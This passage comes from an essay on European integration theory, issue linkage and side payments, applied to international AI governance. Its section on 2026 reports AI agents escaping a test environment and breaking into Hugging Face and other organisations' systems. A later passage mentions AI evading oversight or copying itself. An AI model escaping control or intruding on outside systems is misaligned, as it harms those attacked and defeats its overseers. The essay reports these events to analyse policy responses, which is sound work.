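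One can infer from Kelemen and McNamara that trade in AI products might bring common standards and a court, but that a body able to shut down a data centre would need pressure closer to that of war. Genschel's finding suggests that even that pressure might only produce better-funded national agencies.

### American money and American troops

The United States did much to make integration possible after 1945. It gave western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall aid between 1948 and 1952 and insisted that the recipients plan its use together. In 1954 it lent the High Authority $100 million. American troops in Germany also made it easier for France to accept a stronger German economy.

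But the same protection gave European states less reason to integrate further. Kelemen and McNamara argue that once NATO was responsible for defence, European governments felt little need to centralise their armies. American pressure also had limits. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the plan for a European army failed, but the French Assembly blocked it eight months later.

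No outside power could protect either the United States or China if the other cheated. The United States could offer such protection to its allies, and China to its partners. This would help to build two groups of states, each with its own rules.

### Failing forward

Danger can also come from a common institution that does not work. *Failing Forward?*, a 2016 article by Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier, describes a cycle in which governments with different aims agree on the least that all of them will accept, so the institution they create lacks something it will need in a crisis. When the crisis comes, reversing integration looks worse to them than continuing it, so they add part of what is missing and leave a gap for the next crisis to expose. Each negotiation looks as Moravcsik would expect, but the series as a whole looks more like what Haas's theory describes.

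The euro crisis illustrates these steps. The Maastricht Treaty gave the European Central Bank control of monetary policy but left taxes, spending and bank supervision to national governments, and it barred them from taking on each other's debts. By the end of 2009, investors doubted that Greece could repay what it owed. In the spring of 2010, the other governments lent it money and set up a temporary rescue fund, but the panic still spread.

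In December 2011 the central bank offered commercial banks cheap long-term loans. This seemed to calm the markets for Spanish and Italian government debt, partly because local banks used the loans to buy it. But holding more of this debt made the banks more vulnerable if their government got into financial trouble, and having to rescue failing banks could put the government itself in trouble. The next crisis came in the summer of 2012.

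The repairs of 2012 went further. Mario Draghi, the European Central Bank's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, a permanent rescue fund opened, and governments agreed to let the central bank supervise the largest banks. Common supervision was meant partly to let the rescue fund put money directly into failing banks, but governments ruled this out when Cyprus's banks got into trouble in 2013. German resistance delayed the common deposit insurance that the Commission proposed in 2015.

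The euro therefore still had no common budget to draw on in a deep recession when the pandemic arrived. In July 2020 EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion together and to pay out slightly more than half of it as grants. Germany, which had refused joint debt throughout the euro crisis, accepted it this time. Agreement was easier because the Commission could already borrow on a small scale and had just won governments' support for limited borrowing to back national job protection schemes.

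Scholars disagree about whether this was another half-measure. In a second article, *Failing forward?*, Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) report both sides. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia think the recovery fund was too small to steady the economy, and point out that it was officially temporary. Martin Rhodes thinks leaders went well beyond the minimum they could all accept. Rhodes has the better case on the 2020 negotiations, because grants funded by joint debt went much further than the least willing governments wanted. It is still unclear whether the fund will prove temporary, because its last payments are due by the end of 2026.

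The pandemic also fits only half of the cycle, because the outbreak did not result from an incomplete bargain. The incomplete bargain did, however, make the economic damage more dangerous for countries that shared a currency.

Jones and colleagues expect only some crises to deepen integration. A crisis is more likely to do so when it affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of the arrangement. Deeper integration is also more likely when a common body already has some power in the field, so that it can propose further integration, and when undoing the arrangement would be very expensive.

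### Why the border crisis ended differently

In 2015 the number of people seeking asylum in the EU doubled to nearly 1.3 million. The Schengen agreements had abolished checks at the borders between member countries but left each country to guard its own part of the outer border, and Greece could not cope with the arrivals. Schimmelfennig (2018), in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, compares the refugee crisis with the euro crisis. Both began when a shock from outside exposed an incomplete system. Governments fought over who should bear the burden, and anti-EU parties gained from the quarrel. Within two years of the start of the euro crisis, governments had agreed on most of the main reforms. But two years into the refugee crisis, several of them were still checking passports at their borders with other Schengen members.

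Abandoning the euro would have cost far more than abandoning Schengen. The Swiss bank UBS estimated in 2011 that leaving the euro would cost a weak member 40 to 50% of its annual output in the first year, and Germany 20 to 25%. The most pessimistic estimates for the end of Schengen were about 0.2% of output a year. These are rough forecasts, but even a large error would not close a gap of a hundred to one.

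Governments could also deal with refugees on their own by diverting them to neighbouring countries. Small countries on the Balkan route built fences or helped people travel on. In the euro crisis, a country that investors would no longer lend to had no such option. Every government wanted the others to pay, but all of them preferred paying to a collapse. In the border crisis, countries away from the main routes did quite well without an agreement, so nobody could offer them a good enough reason to take people in. Governments promised to relocate up to 160,000 refugees and had moved about an eighth of that number by June 2017.

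The common bodies also differed in power. Draghi could calm the markets with a promise because the central bank had the money and independence to keep it. Frontex, the EU's border agency, could only support national guards. The Commission proposed letting Frontex send its own guards to a member's border without that government's consent, but the Council and the Parliament refused.

Schimmelfennig, who has defended liberal intergovernmentalism together with Moravcsik, here prefers a neofunctionalist explanation. He accepts that bargaining between governments also predicts both results, but argues that it leaves out how expensive the euro itself had made leaving. His verdict on the border crisis needs some updating, because the EU made a modest repair in 2024, nine years after the crisis. It adopted asylum rules that oblige every government to help the countries under most pressure, though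 a government may pay instead of taking people in.

### The crises that produced nothing

Monnet wrote that Europe would be the sum of the solutions to its crises. Examples are easy to find, partly because crises that lead to new institutions are written about extensively, while those that don't are soon forgotten. Jones and colleagues explicitly reject Monnet's claim as a general rule and include some failures in their collection. When the governments of Hungary and Poland attacked the independence of their courts, the EU hardly used the powers it had. European rulings filled a gap in the rules by widening citizens' rights to live in other member countries. This deepened integration, but it also fed the British resentment that helped the Leave campaign take Britain out of the EU.

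A fair test would start with a list of crises chosen without regard to how they ended. Schimmelfennig's comparison is a small step toward this, because one of its two cases largely failed.

### The alarms of 2026

Two sets of events in 2026 give early evidence on whether this view holds for AI. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations.

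The firmest international response came from the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the office may open investigations as early as December and that fines could reach 3% of annual sales. The incidents led the office to use its enforcement powers for the first time, but it had already held them since August under a law that the EU passed in 2024.

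This fits the condition that a common body needs some power beforehand. The gaps are typical too. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases at all. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in but might not require one next time. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If the failing forward theory holds for Europe, the Commission will use such gaps to ask for clearer powers.

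Outside the EU, the responses were national or advisory. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) criticised both the laboratories' security and the rules for overseeing them, and addressed its remedies to the US government. The UN's scientific panel published an assessment in September, and the Security Council met on AI two days later. None of this gave an international body power over a developer. WAICO's founding agreement dates from the same July, but China had proposed the organisation a year earlier.

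The second alarm came on 2 December, when American security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The companies will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. So far these are measures by one government and two companies.

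The table applies Schimmelfennig's two explanations to all four cases. The entries on AI are inferences, since he wrote about neither.

| Crisis | What a government could do alone | Common body with powers of its own | Common authority gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro, from 2009 | Very little | The European Central Bank | A great deal |
| Schengen, from 2015 | Close its borders | None of any strength | Little by 2017, somewhat more in 2024 |
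| AI agents breaking into outside systems, 2026 | Regulate its own developers and protect its networks, but not control laboratories abroad | The Commission, for the EU market | None so far |
| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | Replace its own encryption | None | None so far |

Both AI cases look more like Schengen than like the euro. A government can harden its networks without asking anyone, and it could leave the network of safety institutes with almost no consequences. The break-ins are also only months old, while the main euro reforms took about two years, so it is still early. A stronger test would be an incident that did serious damage in several countries and none of them could have prevented alone. If governments had still responded only with national measures two or three years later, this view would be of little use for AI. The cycle of failure and repair also assumes that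 members can try again after each failure.

### A dangerous rival and a dangerous technology

The threats that Riker and Rosato had in mind were hostile states. If governments fear another state with better AI, the same reasoning implies that two blocs will form. The United States and its allies might share test results and chip controls, and China might do something similar with its partners. Each bloc could develop fairly strong institutions, which would make an agreement between the blocs harder.

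A danger from AI itself would threaten both the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that neither government gains if AI systems copy themselves, evade oversight or build their own successors. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and on which work must pause when the signs appear. Each side would hold back only if it were confident that the other was too, so the pact would have to make cheating easy to detect, with consequences serious enough to deter it.

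The border crisis is a reason for caution about the view that threats force states together. Refugees arriving in Greece were a problem for the whole Schengen area, and governments still built fences. A shared danger brings states together when acting alone does not work. Acting alone may not work against an AI system that nobody can stop at a border, but it did work against the break-ins in 2026.

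Rivalry and technological danger are also hard to separate. Weak encryption exposes everyone, but whoever learns the details first can use them to read other people's messages. The companies had good reason to inform American agencies and keep their methods secret, but the Chinese government may see that decision as an advantage for American intelligence. Neither government gains much from an agent that escapes its developer's control, so such incidents are a better basis for cooperation. The incident channel that the two governments proposed in September would suit them, although its timing does not prove that the summer's break-ins were the cause.

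The effect of an incident then depends largely on how governments interpret it. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the UN panel treats the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that agents can adopt goals of their own, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blame poor oversight by the company and want to rely on corporate liability, which needs only national courts. Both readings were possible because an American company's agents had attacked another company's platform. Had agents from a Chinese laboratory broken into an American hospital, many people in Washington would have called it an attack by China.

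## Whether linked deals and side payments can buy agreement

A government that does not fear an AI disaster enough to admit foreign inspectors might still admit them in return for something else it wants. Other governments could offer this through issue linkage, which means settling two or more issues in one package so that gains on one make up for losses on another. They could also offer a side payment, which is money, technology or privileges that one party gives another to win its consent. The two methods overlap, since a state that brings money into talks about something else has in effect added an issue.

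If Hoffmann was right that gains on other issues cannot make up for a loss on a vital one, no package deal will persuade a state to give outsiders access to a laboratory that does military work.

### What holds a package together

Haas distinguished tactical, fragmented and substantive linkage in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), five years after declaring regional integration theory obsolete. He explained the distinction again in *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991), a book about how international organisations change.

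In a tactical linkage, a negotiator links unrelated issues to win a concession they could not get on the main issue alone. At the UN's Law of the Sea conference (1973–1982), developing countries tied ships' right of passage through straits to mining on the deep seabed. Haas explains that they had no other way to make stronger countries accept international control of the mining. He expects such agreements to last only as long as the interests behind them, and later events fit that expectation. The convention covered both subjects, but the United States refused to sign it because of the mining rules, while still claiming the rights of passage as established custom. In 1994 governments rewrote much of the mining part.

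Fragmented linkage holds together a coalition whose members share a broad goal but disagree on how the parts of the package would achieve it. Members are unsure who will gain from which part, so staying together seems safer. Haas's example is the bloc of developing countries that demanded a new international economic order in 1975. Ten years later, recession and debt had forced them to break up the package.

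In a substantive linkage, the parties share an explanation of how the issues depend on each other. Haas expects these packages to last longest because the parties cannot drop one part without spoiling the rest. He offers this as a classification, though, and does not claim to have tested it. Expert agreement can also break down, as it did over nuclear energy between the 1960s and the late 1970s.

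A trade of chips for inspections could be either substantive or tactical, though Haas did not apply these categories to AI. Companies train models on chips, so a supplier that can check how a buyer uses them has less reason to withhold them. If Washington and Beijing both accept that reasoning, the linkage is substantive. If Beijing believes that Washington would try to keep China behind no matter what Chinese laboratories did, the linkage is only tactical and will last until one side no longer needs what the other offers.

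### A package in numbers

Suppose state X wants to inspect state Y's AI training, and Y wants to buy X's chips. Without a deal, both get nothing.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of Y's training | +4 | −2 |
| Access to X's chips | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +3 | +1 |

Y would refuse inspection by itself, and X would refuse to sell the chips by itself. Both would accept the package.

Rivals may also care how much the other side gains. In the 1980s the American political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that this concern for relative gains makes cooperation much harder than it would be if each side counted only its own gains. If each side subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own, X values the package at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and Y values it at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Y therefore refuses, even though the package would leave it better off than before.

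A side payment can make the deal acceptable to both sides. If X transfers an amount *t* to Y, X gains 3 − *t* and Y gains 1 + *t*. After the subtraction, Y's value is −0.5 + 1.5*t*, which is positive if *t* is more than 1/3. X's value is 2.5 − 1.5*t*, which is positive if *t* is less than 5/3. Both sides therefore accept the deal if the transfer is between 1/3 and 5/3.

More generally, if each side subtracts a share *k* of the other's gain from its own, both accept any transfer between (3*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*) and (3 − *k*)/(1 + *k*). This range shrinks as the rivalry intensifies and *k* rises.

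| Share of the rival's gain subtracted | Y's value without a transfer | Transfers that leave both better off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None needed, but anything below 3 would do |
| Half | −0.5 | Between 1/3 and 5/3 |
| Four-fifths | −1.4 | Between 7/9 and 11/9 |
| All | −2 | None |

In the last case, a transfer of 1 leaves each side with a gain of 2, which both then count as zero. Any other amount makes one side feel worse off.

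The example treats the transfer as money, which is worth the same to both sides. Transferring extra chips instead would be awkward, because they would add to the capabilities that worry X. If X's loss of 1 on the chips already reflects its fear of a stronger Y, subtracting Y's gain as well counts that fear twice and makes the deal look worse than it is.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

Most evidence for linkage comes from signed treaties, which provide little information about offers that failed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched diplomatic histories for failed talks on military alliances and added them to a database of alliances that states formed. Governments usually negotiate alliances and trade separately, so a trade offer during alliance talks is clearly a linkage. Poast then matched talks that included such an offer with talks that did not but were similar in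 factors such as army size and the number of states involved.

From 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, a figure Poast also reported in a doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. Historians may have left out some failed offers, and after allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points, which is still substantial.

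The offers did not work in every period. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) found that between 1815 and 1859 they seem to have lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though from very few cases. An offer has to contain something the other side wants, and many governments did not see open trade as worth having before 1860, when Britain and France signed the first major free trade treaty between European powers.

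Linkage was also rare. Of 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, 181 ended in agreement and only 20 included an economic offer, 12 on trade and 8 on aid. In one of the aid offers, in 1877, the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli asked Austria-Hungary "How much money do you want?" but failed to secure an alliance. The main result therefore rests on at most a dozen trade offers. Governments may also have made these offers mainly when they thought a deal was close, and matching can only partly correct for that.

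The United States and China are rivals, not alliance partners, but rivals have also accepted payment. In 1990 West Germany promised the Soviet Union 12 billion marks, plus 3 billion in interest-free credit, to help withdraw and rehouse its troops, and Moscow accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Unlike China today, the Soviet government was desperately short of money.

### What European governments paid for

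Belgium's coal mines had high costs and would have struggled in a common market. For the first five years of the Coal and Steel Community, German and Dutch mines paid a levy to support them, at first up to 1.5% of their receipts. The money helped to win Belgium's consent, and Belgium stayed in the Community, so the payment succeeded politically. But it did little to make the mines competitive, and when demand for coal fell in 1958 they were soon in serious trouble. The High Authority had to let Belgium partly close off its market.

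The Treaty of Rome is often described as an exchange between German industry and French farming, which is too simple, partly because French industry also wanted to export. But the treaty did include a clear side payment, a $581 million development fund for overseas territories. Germany paid $200 million into the fund, and most of the money went to French possessions.

The farm part of the exchange was less secure, because the treaty set a timetable for cutting industrial tariffs but left the farm policy for later. To protect itself, France refused at the end of 1961 to enter the next stage of the common market until the others adopted the first common farm rules. Ministers stopped the clock on 31 December and negotiated until 14 January. In 1964 France threatened to stop taking part in the Community unless it set a common cereal price. *Negotiating the Common Agricultural Policy* describes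 how the German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, gave in despite his promises to German farmers. The exchange worked because it came in stages, and France could hold back the next stage until it got what it had been promised.

In February 1988 the governments agreed to double the Community's regional funds by 1993. The main beneficiaries were Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland, which feared that the single market would favour richer countries. Moravcsik wrote in 1991 that the large states struck the bargains and bought off the smaller ones with side payments. But the poorer members had ratified the Single European Act by the summer of 1987, with only a general promise of help. The money looks more like a payment for their continued cooperation, since the single market still needed nearly 300 new laws.

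The link was much more direct at Maastricht. The Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, threatened to block the treaty unless poorer members received more, and they got the Cohesion Fund, worth about 15 billion ecus (the euro's predecessor) from 1993 to 1999. Recipients needed a plan for meeting the future euro's budget rules, and ministers could suspend new payments. In March 2012, ministers voted to suspend €495 million for Hungary because of its deficit. Hungary changed its budget, and they lifted the suspension in June, before it took effect.

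These payments went to members with weaker economies or more to lose, and none of the recipients was a military rival of the members that paid. Europe's record therefore gives more hope of winning over countries that buy chips and host data centres than of winning over China.

### How a package failed in 1965

The Community's temporary arrangement for financing the farm policy was due to run out on 30 June 1965. France, whose farmers gained most from the policy, wanted a longer arrangement. Walter Hallstein, the Commission's first president, saw a chance to get something in return. In March 1965 the Commission proposed a package that Bajon, in *The European Commissioners and the Empty Chair Crisis of 1965-66*, calls a "triptych". It would have financed the farm policy until 1970, given the Community its own income instead of contributions from governments, and given the European Parliament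 more say over the budget. Deschamps (1997), in *The 'empty chair' policy*, adds that it would also have expanded the Commission's role.

Hallstein had a serious argument for tying these together. National parliaments would lose control of money that no longer passed through national budgets, and the Dutch in particular insisted that the European Parliament should gain that control. In Haas's terms, the Commission could regard this as substantive linkage. To President de Gaulle it looked tactical, because his partners had already promised France a farm policy and the Commission was now asking for a further concession in return. Hallstein made things worse by outlining the plan to the European Parliament a week before the governments received it. De Gaulle also objected that majority voting in the Council was due to spread to many more subjects on 1 January 1966.

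At the meeting on 30 June, France disagreed with all five of its partners over how to finance the farm policy, according to CVCE. France was willing to keep national contributions until 1970, which would have removed the main reason for strengthening the Parliament. Several of the others would not commit for that long without the rest of the package. At about two in the morning, the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, who was chairing, ended the meeting. Ministers had often kept negotiating past a deadline as if the clock had stopped, but this time he refused to do so. CVCE's *The empty chair crisis* records that he briefed de Gaulle later that day. France then recalled its ambassador to the Community, and its ministers stopped attending the Council.

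Within weeks the Commission offered to postpone the Community's own income until 1970 and said nothing more about the Parliament's powers. France still stayed away, which suggests that farm money was no longer the main issue. At a press conference in September, de Gaulle attacked both the Commission's ambitions and the coming majority votes.

The other five members kept meeting without France, refused to change the treaty and invited the French government to a special session on the dispute. At home, the leaders of the main farmers' union turned against de Gaulle, and in that December's presidential election he needed a second round to beat François Mitterrand. After that he agreed to talks in Luxembourg.

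In the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, the governments agreed that when a decision touched very important national interests, ministers would try to find a solution that all of them could accept. France added that talks must then continue until everyone agreed, and the other five recorded that they disagreed. French ministers returned in February, and in May the governments settled the farm finances. The treaty still provided for majority votes, but for most of the next twenty years governments avoided outvoting each other on anything important.

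An added issue can defeat a deal that would have passed without it. If France objected to the new powers for Brussels more than it valued the farm money, no French government would have accepted both. The package's failure also counts against Haas's hopes for the Commission as a mediator. A mediator needs the parties' trust, and the Commission stood to gain power from the package it was proposing.

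Yet in 1970, after de Gaulle had resigned, the six governments adopted a deal quite similar to the one that failed in 1965. His successor, Georges Pompidou, wanted to make the farm finances permanent before Britain joined, and the others wanted Britain in. The Community got its own income, and the Parliament got limited powers over the budget. The linkage was therefore possible once France wanted something it could not get by waiting. Hoffmann could fairly answer that France kept its veto in 1970 and so gave up nothing vital.

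### Chips, markets and shared benefits

If nobody trains a dangerous model, every country is safer, including those that did nothing to help, so each government is tempted to leave the effort to others. One remedy, described in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004), is to link a good that everyone enjoys to one that members can keep for themselves. Advanced chips are an example of the second kind.

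*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries that do not accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the proposed agreement, a new International AI Agency would set safety standards for training frontier models and monitor whether states met them. States that did not could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Only a handful of governments would have to enforce the import limit, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial steps in making these chips.

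Belfield would build the agreement gradually. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and keep a register, which could begin with reports from six companies. They would then add random audits and, later, security features inside the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase. Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, and admits that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits. But export controls already deny China the best chips, and the agreement would at least give it a way to earn access.

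The United States has since tried something similar on a small scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. So access to chips can persuade a country that badly wants them to accept some oversight. But this oversight was mainly meant to keep China from getting or using the chips, not to check the safety of the models trained on them.

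Washington has traded China's access to chips for other things. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a less powerful chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue. That autumn it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both deals were tactical linkages, and neither included safety conditions. Each such deal also leaves Washington with less to offer China later in exchange for inspections.

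The EU makes few of these chips, so its best offer is market access. It could, for example, accept another country's safety certificates in place of its own tests if that country let European inspectors see how its laboratories worked. But a stronger partner can use the same tactic to discourage regulation. Belfield's plan would withhold chips from countries that regulate too little, whereas in August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and rules discriminated against American companies.

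Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that linkage works better inside an established institution because the institution makes it more credible that the issues will stay together. The argument is based on farm trade talks. If it also holds for AI, European governments can link issues more credibly than the United States and China can in their bilateral dialogue.

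Benefit sharing means giving countries without frontier developers some of the gains from AI, as money, computing power or access to models. Belfield's proposed agency would promote the use of AI as well as its safety, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. In 2024 a French government commission recommended a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a separate scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. In February 2026 António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund, which is less than the cost of one of the largest AI data centres. WAICO's promise to help poorer members build AI capabilities has a similar appeal.

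Most of these proposals ask for little or nothing in return. They may be good development policy, but a side payment has to come with conditions. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a better model, because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 its members created a fund of $160 million for developing countries and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. Agreement was easier because chemical companies were already developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas nobody has a substitute for a frontier model.

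| Offer | Whose consent it might win | Whether the giver can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Gulf states and other large buyers, and China if its own chips stay well behind | Only by stopping future deliveries |
| Market access | Countries whose companies sell AI abroad | Yes, by changing the rules |
| Money | Countries without frontier developers | Not once they have spent it |
| Computing time or access to models | The same countries | Yes, at once |

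### Chips now, inspections later

Once Y has X's chips, it can keep them and send the inspectors home. Y then gains 3 without the loss of 2 from inspections, and X loses 1 for nothing. X can protect itself by selling chips one year at a time and ending the deal for good if Y cheats.

Suppose the payoffs in the first table recur every year, and X discovers any cheating at the end of the year. Y gets 1 a year if it keeps its word, or 3 once if it cheats. If Y values each year's gain at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, keeping its word is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *d*). That is more than 3 only if *d* is above 2/3. X could also cheat, by accepting the inspections and keeping its chips, and would then get 4 once instead of 3 a year. X does better by keeping its word if *d* is above 1/4.

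The fraction *d* reflects both patience and the chance that the deal will still exist next year. If Y sees a 40% chance each year that Washington will cancel the deal, *d* cannot be higher than 0.6, and Y does better by cheating at once. Foreign governments have reason to worry about cancellation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that set chip quotas for most countries and let them earn larger quotas by making security commitments. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

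Belfield responds to the problem of delivered chips by arguing that they are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cut off from them soon falls behind at the frontier. This is a good point about the chips, but Y also keeps every model it has already trained on them. The threat of a cutoff also weakens as Y's own chips improve. If Y comes to value X's chips at 2 instead of 3, the package is worth nothing to it. China's push to make its own chips could reduce the value it places on foreign chips by that much.

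Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed permission. Selling them would be more like leasing them, but the buyer would depend on its rival to keep them running. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its chips, and the company denied that they had any "kill switches". The Chinese government is therefore unlikely to pay for chips that are designed to have one. X could get the same control without special hardware by renting out computing time in its own data centres, though Y would have to run its models on machines that X could monitor.

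Inspections are not fully reversible either, because inspectors cannot unlearn how a laboratory works. Both sides therefore risk a permanent loss, which is a reason to begin with a small exchange.

In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and accepted international inspection in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The oil had helped to keep inspectors at the known site, but it gave them no access to places the agreement did not cover, and a hidden data centre would pose the same problem for an AI agreement.

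Some evidence suggests that continuing benefits make promises more reliable. Poast's dissertation studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and face an unusually high risk of invasion. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were occupied less often, and their allies broke the terms less often. But governments may have written trade provisions mainly into the alliances they already took most seriously.

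### Refusals at different prices

Those who believe in linkage think a government that refuses inspection for 10,000 chips may accept it for 100,000, if inspection is merely a burden. On Hoffmann's view, offering more chips should make no difference if inspection touches a vital interest, and a very generous offer may only make the government suspicious.

To test this, a government would have to offer China a specific number of chips for a specific right, such as a year's access to one data centre, and raise the offer after each refusal. If China refused every offer, that would be strong evidence for Hoffmann's view. If it accepted, that would show that chips can buy some access, but a binding limit on training would be a much larger concession. Researchers would also need records of failed offers, as Poast did, and governments usually keep those secret for decades.

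The chip sales to the Gulf could provide evidence sooner. The United States might add tests of the models trained there to its security conditions, and the two Gulf governments would have to decide whether the chips were worth accepting the tests. If either government agreed and later broke the conditions, the United States would have to choose between enforcing them and protecting Nvidia's sales.

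## Whether technical bodies grow into political authority

A government that accepted inspections in exchange for chips would need someone competent to carry them out, and the obvious candidates are the institutes that already test AI models. Neofunctionalists think such a technical body can gain authority over governments, provided its work depends on related subjects and someone influential benefits from its growth. Their critics expect governments to confine it to its original task, or to cut it back once it becomes a nuisance, and each side has good examples.

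### Haas's test of his own theory

Haas tried out his theory on a worldwide body in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization (ILO). In their introduction to a new edition, Ruggie and three other scholars (2008) explain that Haas chose the ILO for its long history and because it dealt with workers' rights and the welfare state, which also mattered in European integration. Haas had meant to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, but he cut short his research in Geneva when his son fell ill.

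The ILO dates from 1919. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's conference. The conference can adopt a convention, such as one on child labour, by a two-thirds majority. Governments must then put the convention before their legislatures, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

The ILO went on to gain some authority. In 1926 it set up a committee of experts to examine governments' reports on the conventions they had ratified. In 1951 its governing body, which includes unions and employers, created another committee to sort complaints about the right to form unions. Serious cases were supposed to go on to a separate commission, but only with the accused government's consent, and governments kept refusing. So the committee began to examine the complaints itself, even those against countries that had never ratified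 the relevant conventions. This is very close to what Haas's theory predicts, since the unions had an interest in the task and an existing body took it on without a new treaty.

The committee can still only make recommendations. Haas concluded that the ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law but could not overcome its members' political differences. Governments, employers and unions had no common ideology, and could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services". Western employers objected for years to sitting with Soviet "employers" who worked for the state. The United States left the organisation from 1977 to 1980, partly because it thought the ILO had become too political.

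### How nuclear inspectors gained access

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the best candidate for a technical service that grew into something more powerful. Under its statute, which came into force in 1957, it promoted civil nuclear energy and could inspect only projects that it had helped to supply or that governments asked it to inspect.

The agency's authority first grew substantially through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which obliges every member without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all its nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that this became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They had no such shared interest in 1946, when the Soviet Union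 rejected the American Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.

Under the 1970 system, inspectors normally visited agreed points at sites that the government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting regularly. Checking declared material did little to detect such a programme, because a government could leave a building off the list.

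The agency's director general, Hans Blix, used the discovery to ask for more information and wider access. From 1993 the agency's staff drew up a programme that separated the measures they could take under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the agency's board, which consists of governments, approved the second group as a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also declare nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice and take samples from surfaces, soil and water.

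This was "build-up" in Schmitter's scheme, because the agency gained authority without taking on new subjects. Neofunctionalism explains why the staff had a plan ready and why checks on declared sites led to checks on undeclared ones. But it took a war to expose the problem, and governments controlled each step. The protocol applies only to states that accept it. More than 140 have, but Brazil and Argentina have not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

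The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civil sites to open to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the American protocol lets the United States exclude anything it considers important to national security. So the agency's authority grew for forty years without reaching the weapons programmes of the countries that did most to create it. If AI inspections developed in the same way, inspectors would reach a data centre in Malaysia long before a laboratory in California or Beijing.

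### Two bodies that their members stopped

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995 with unusually strong powers. Under the older trade rules, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case.

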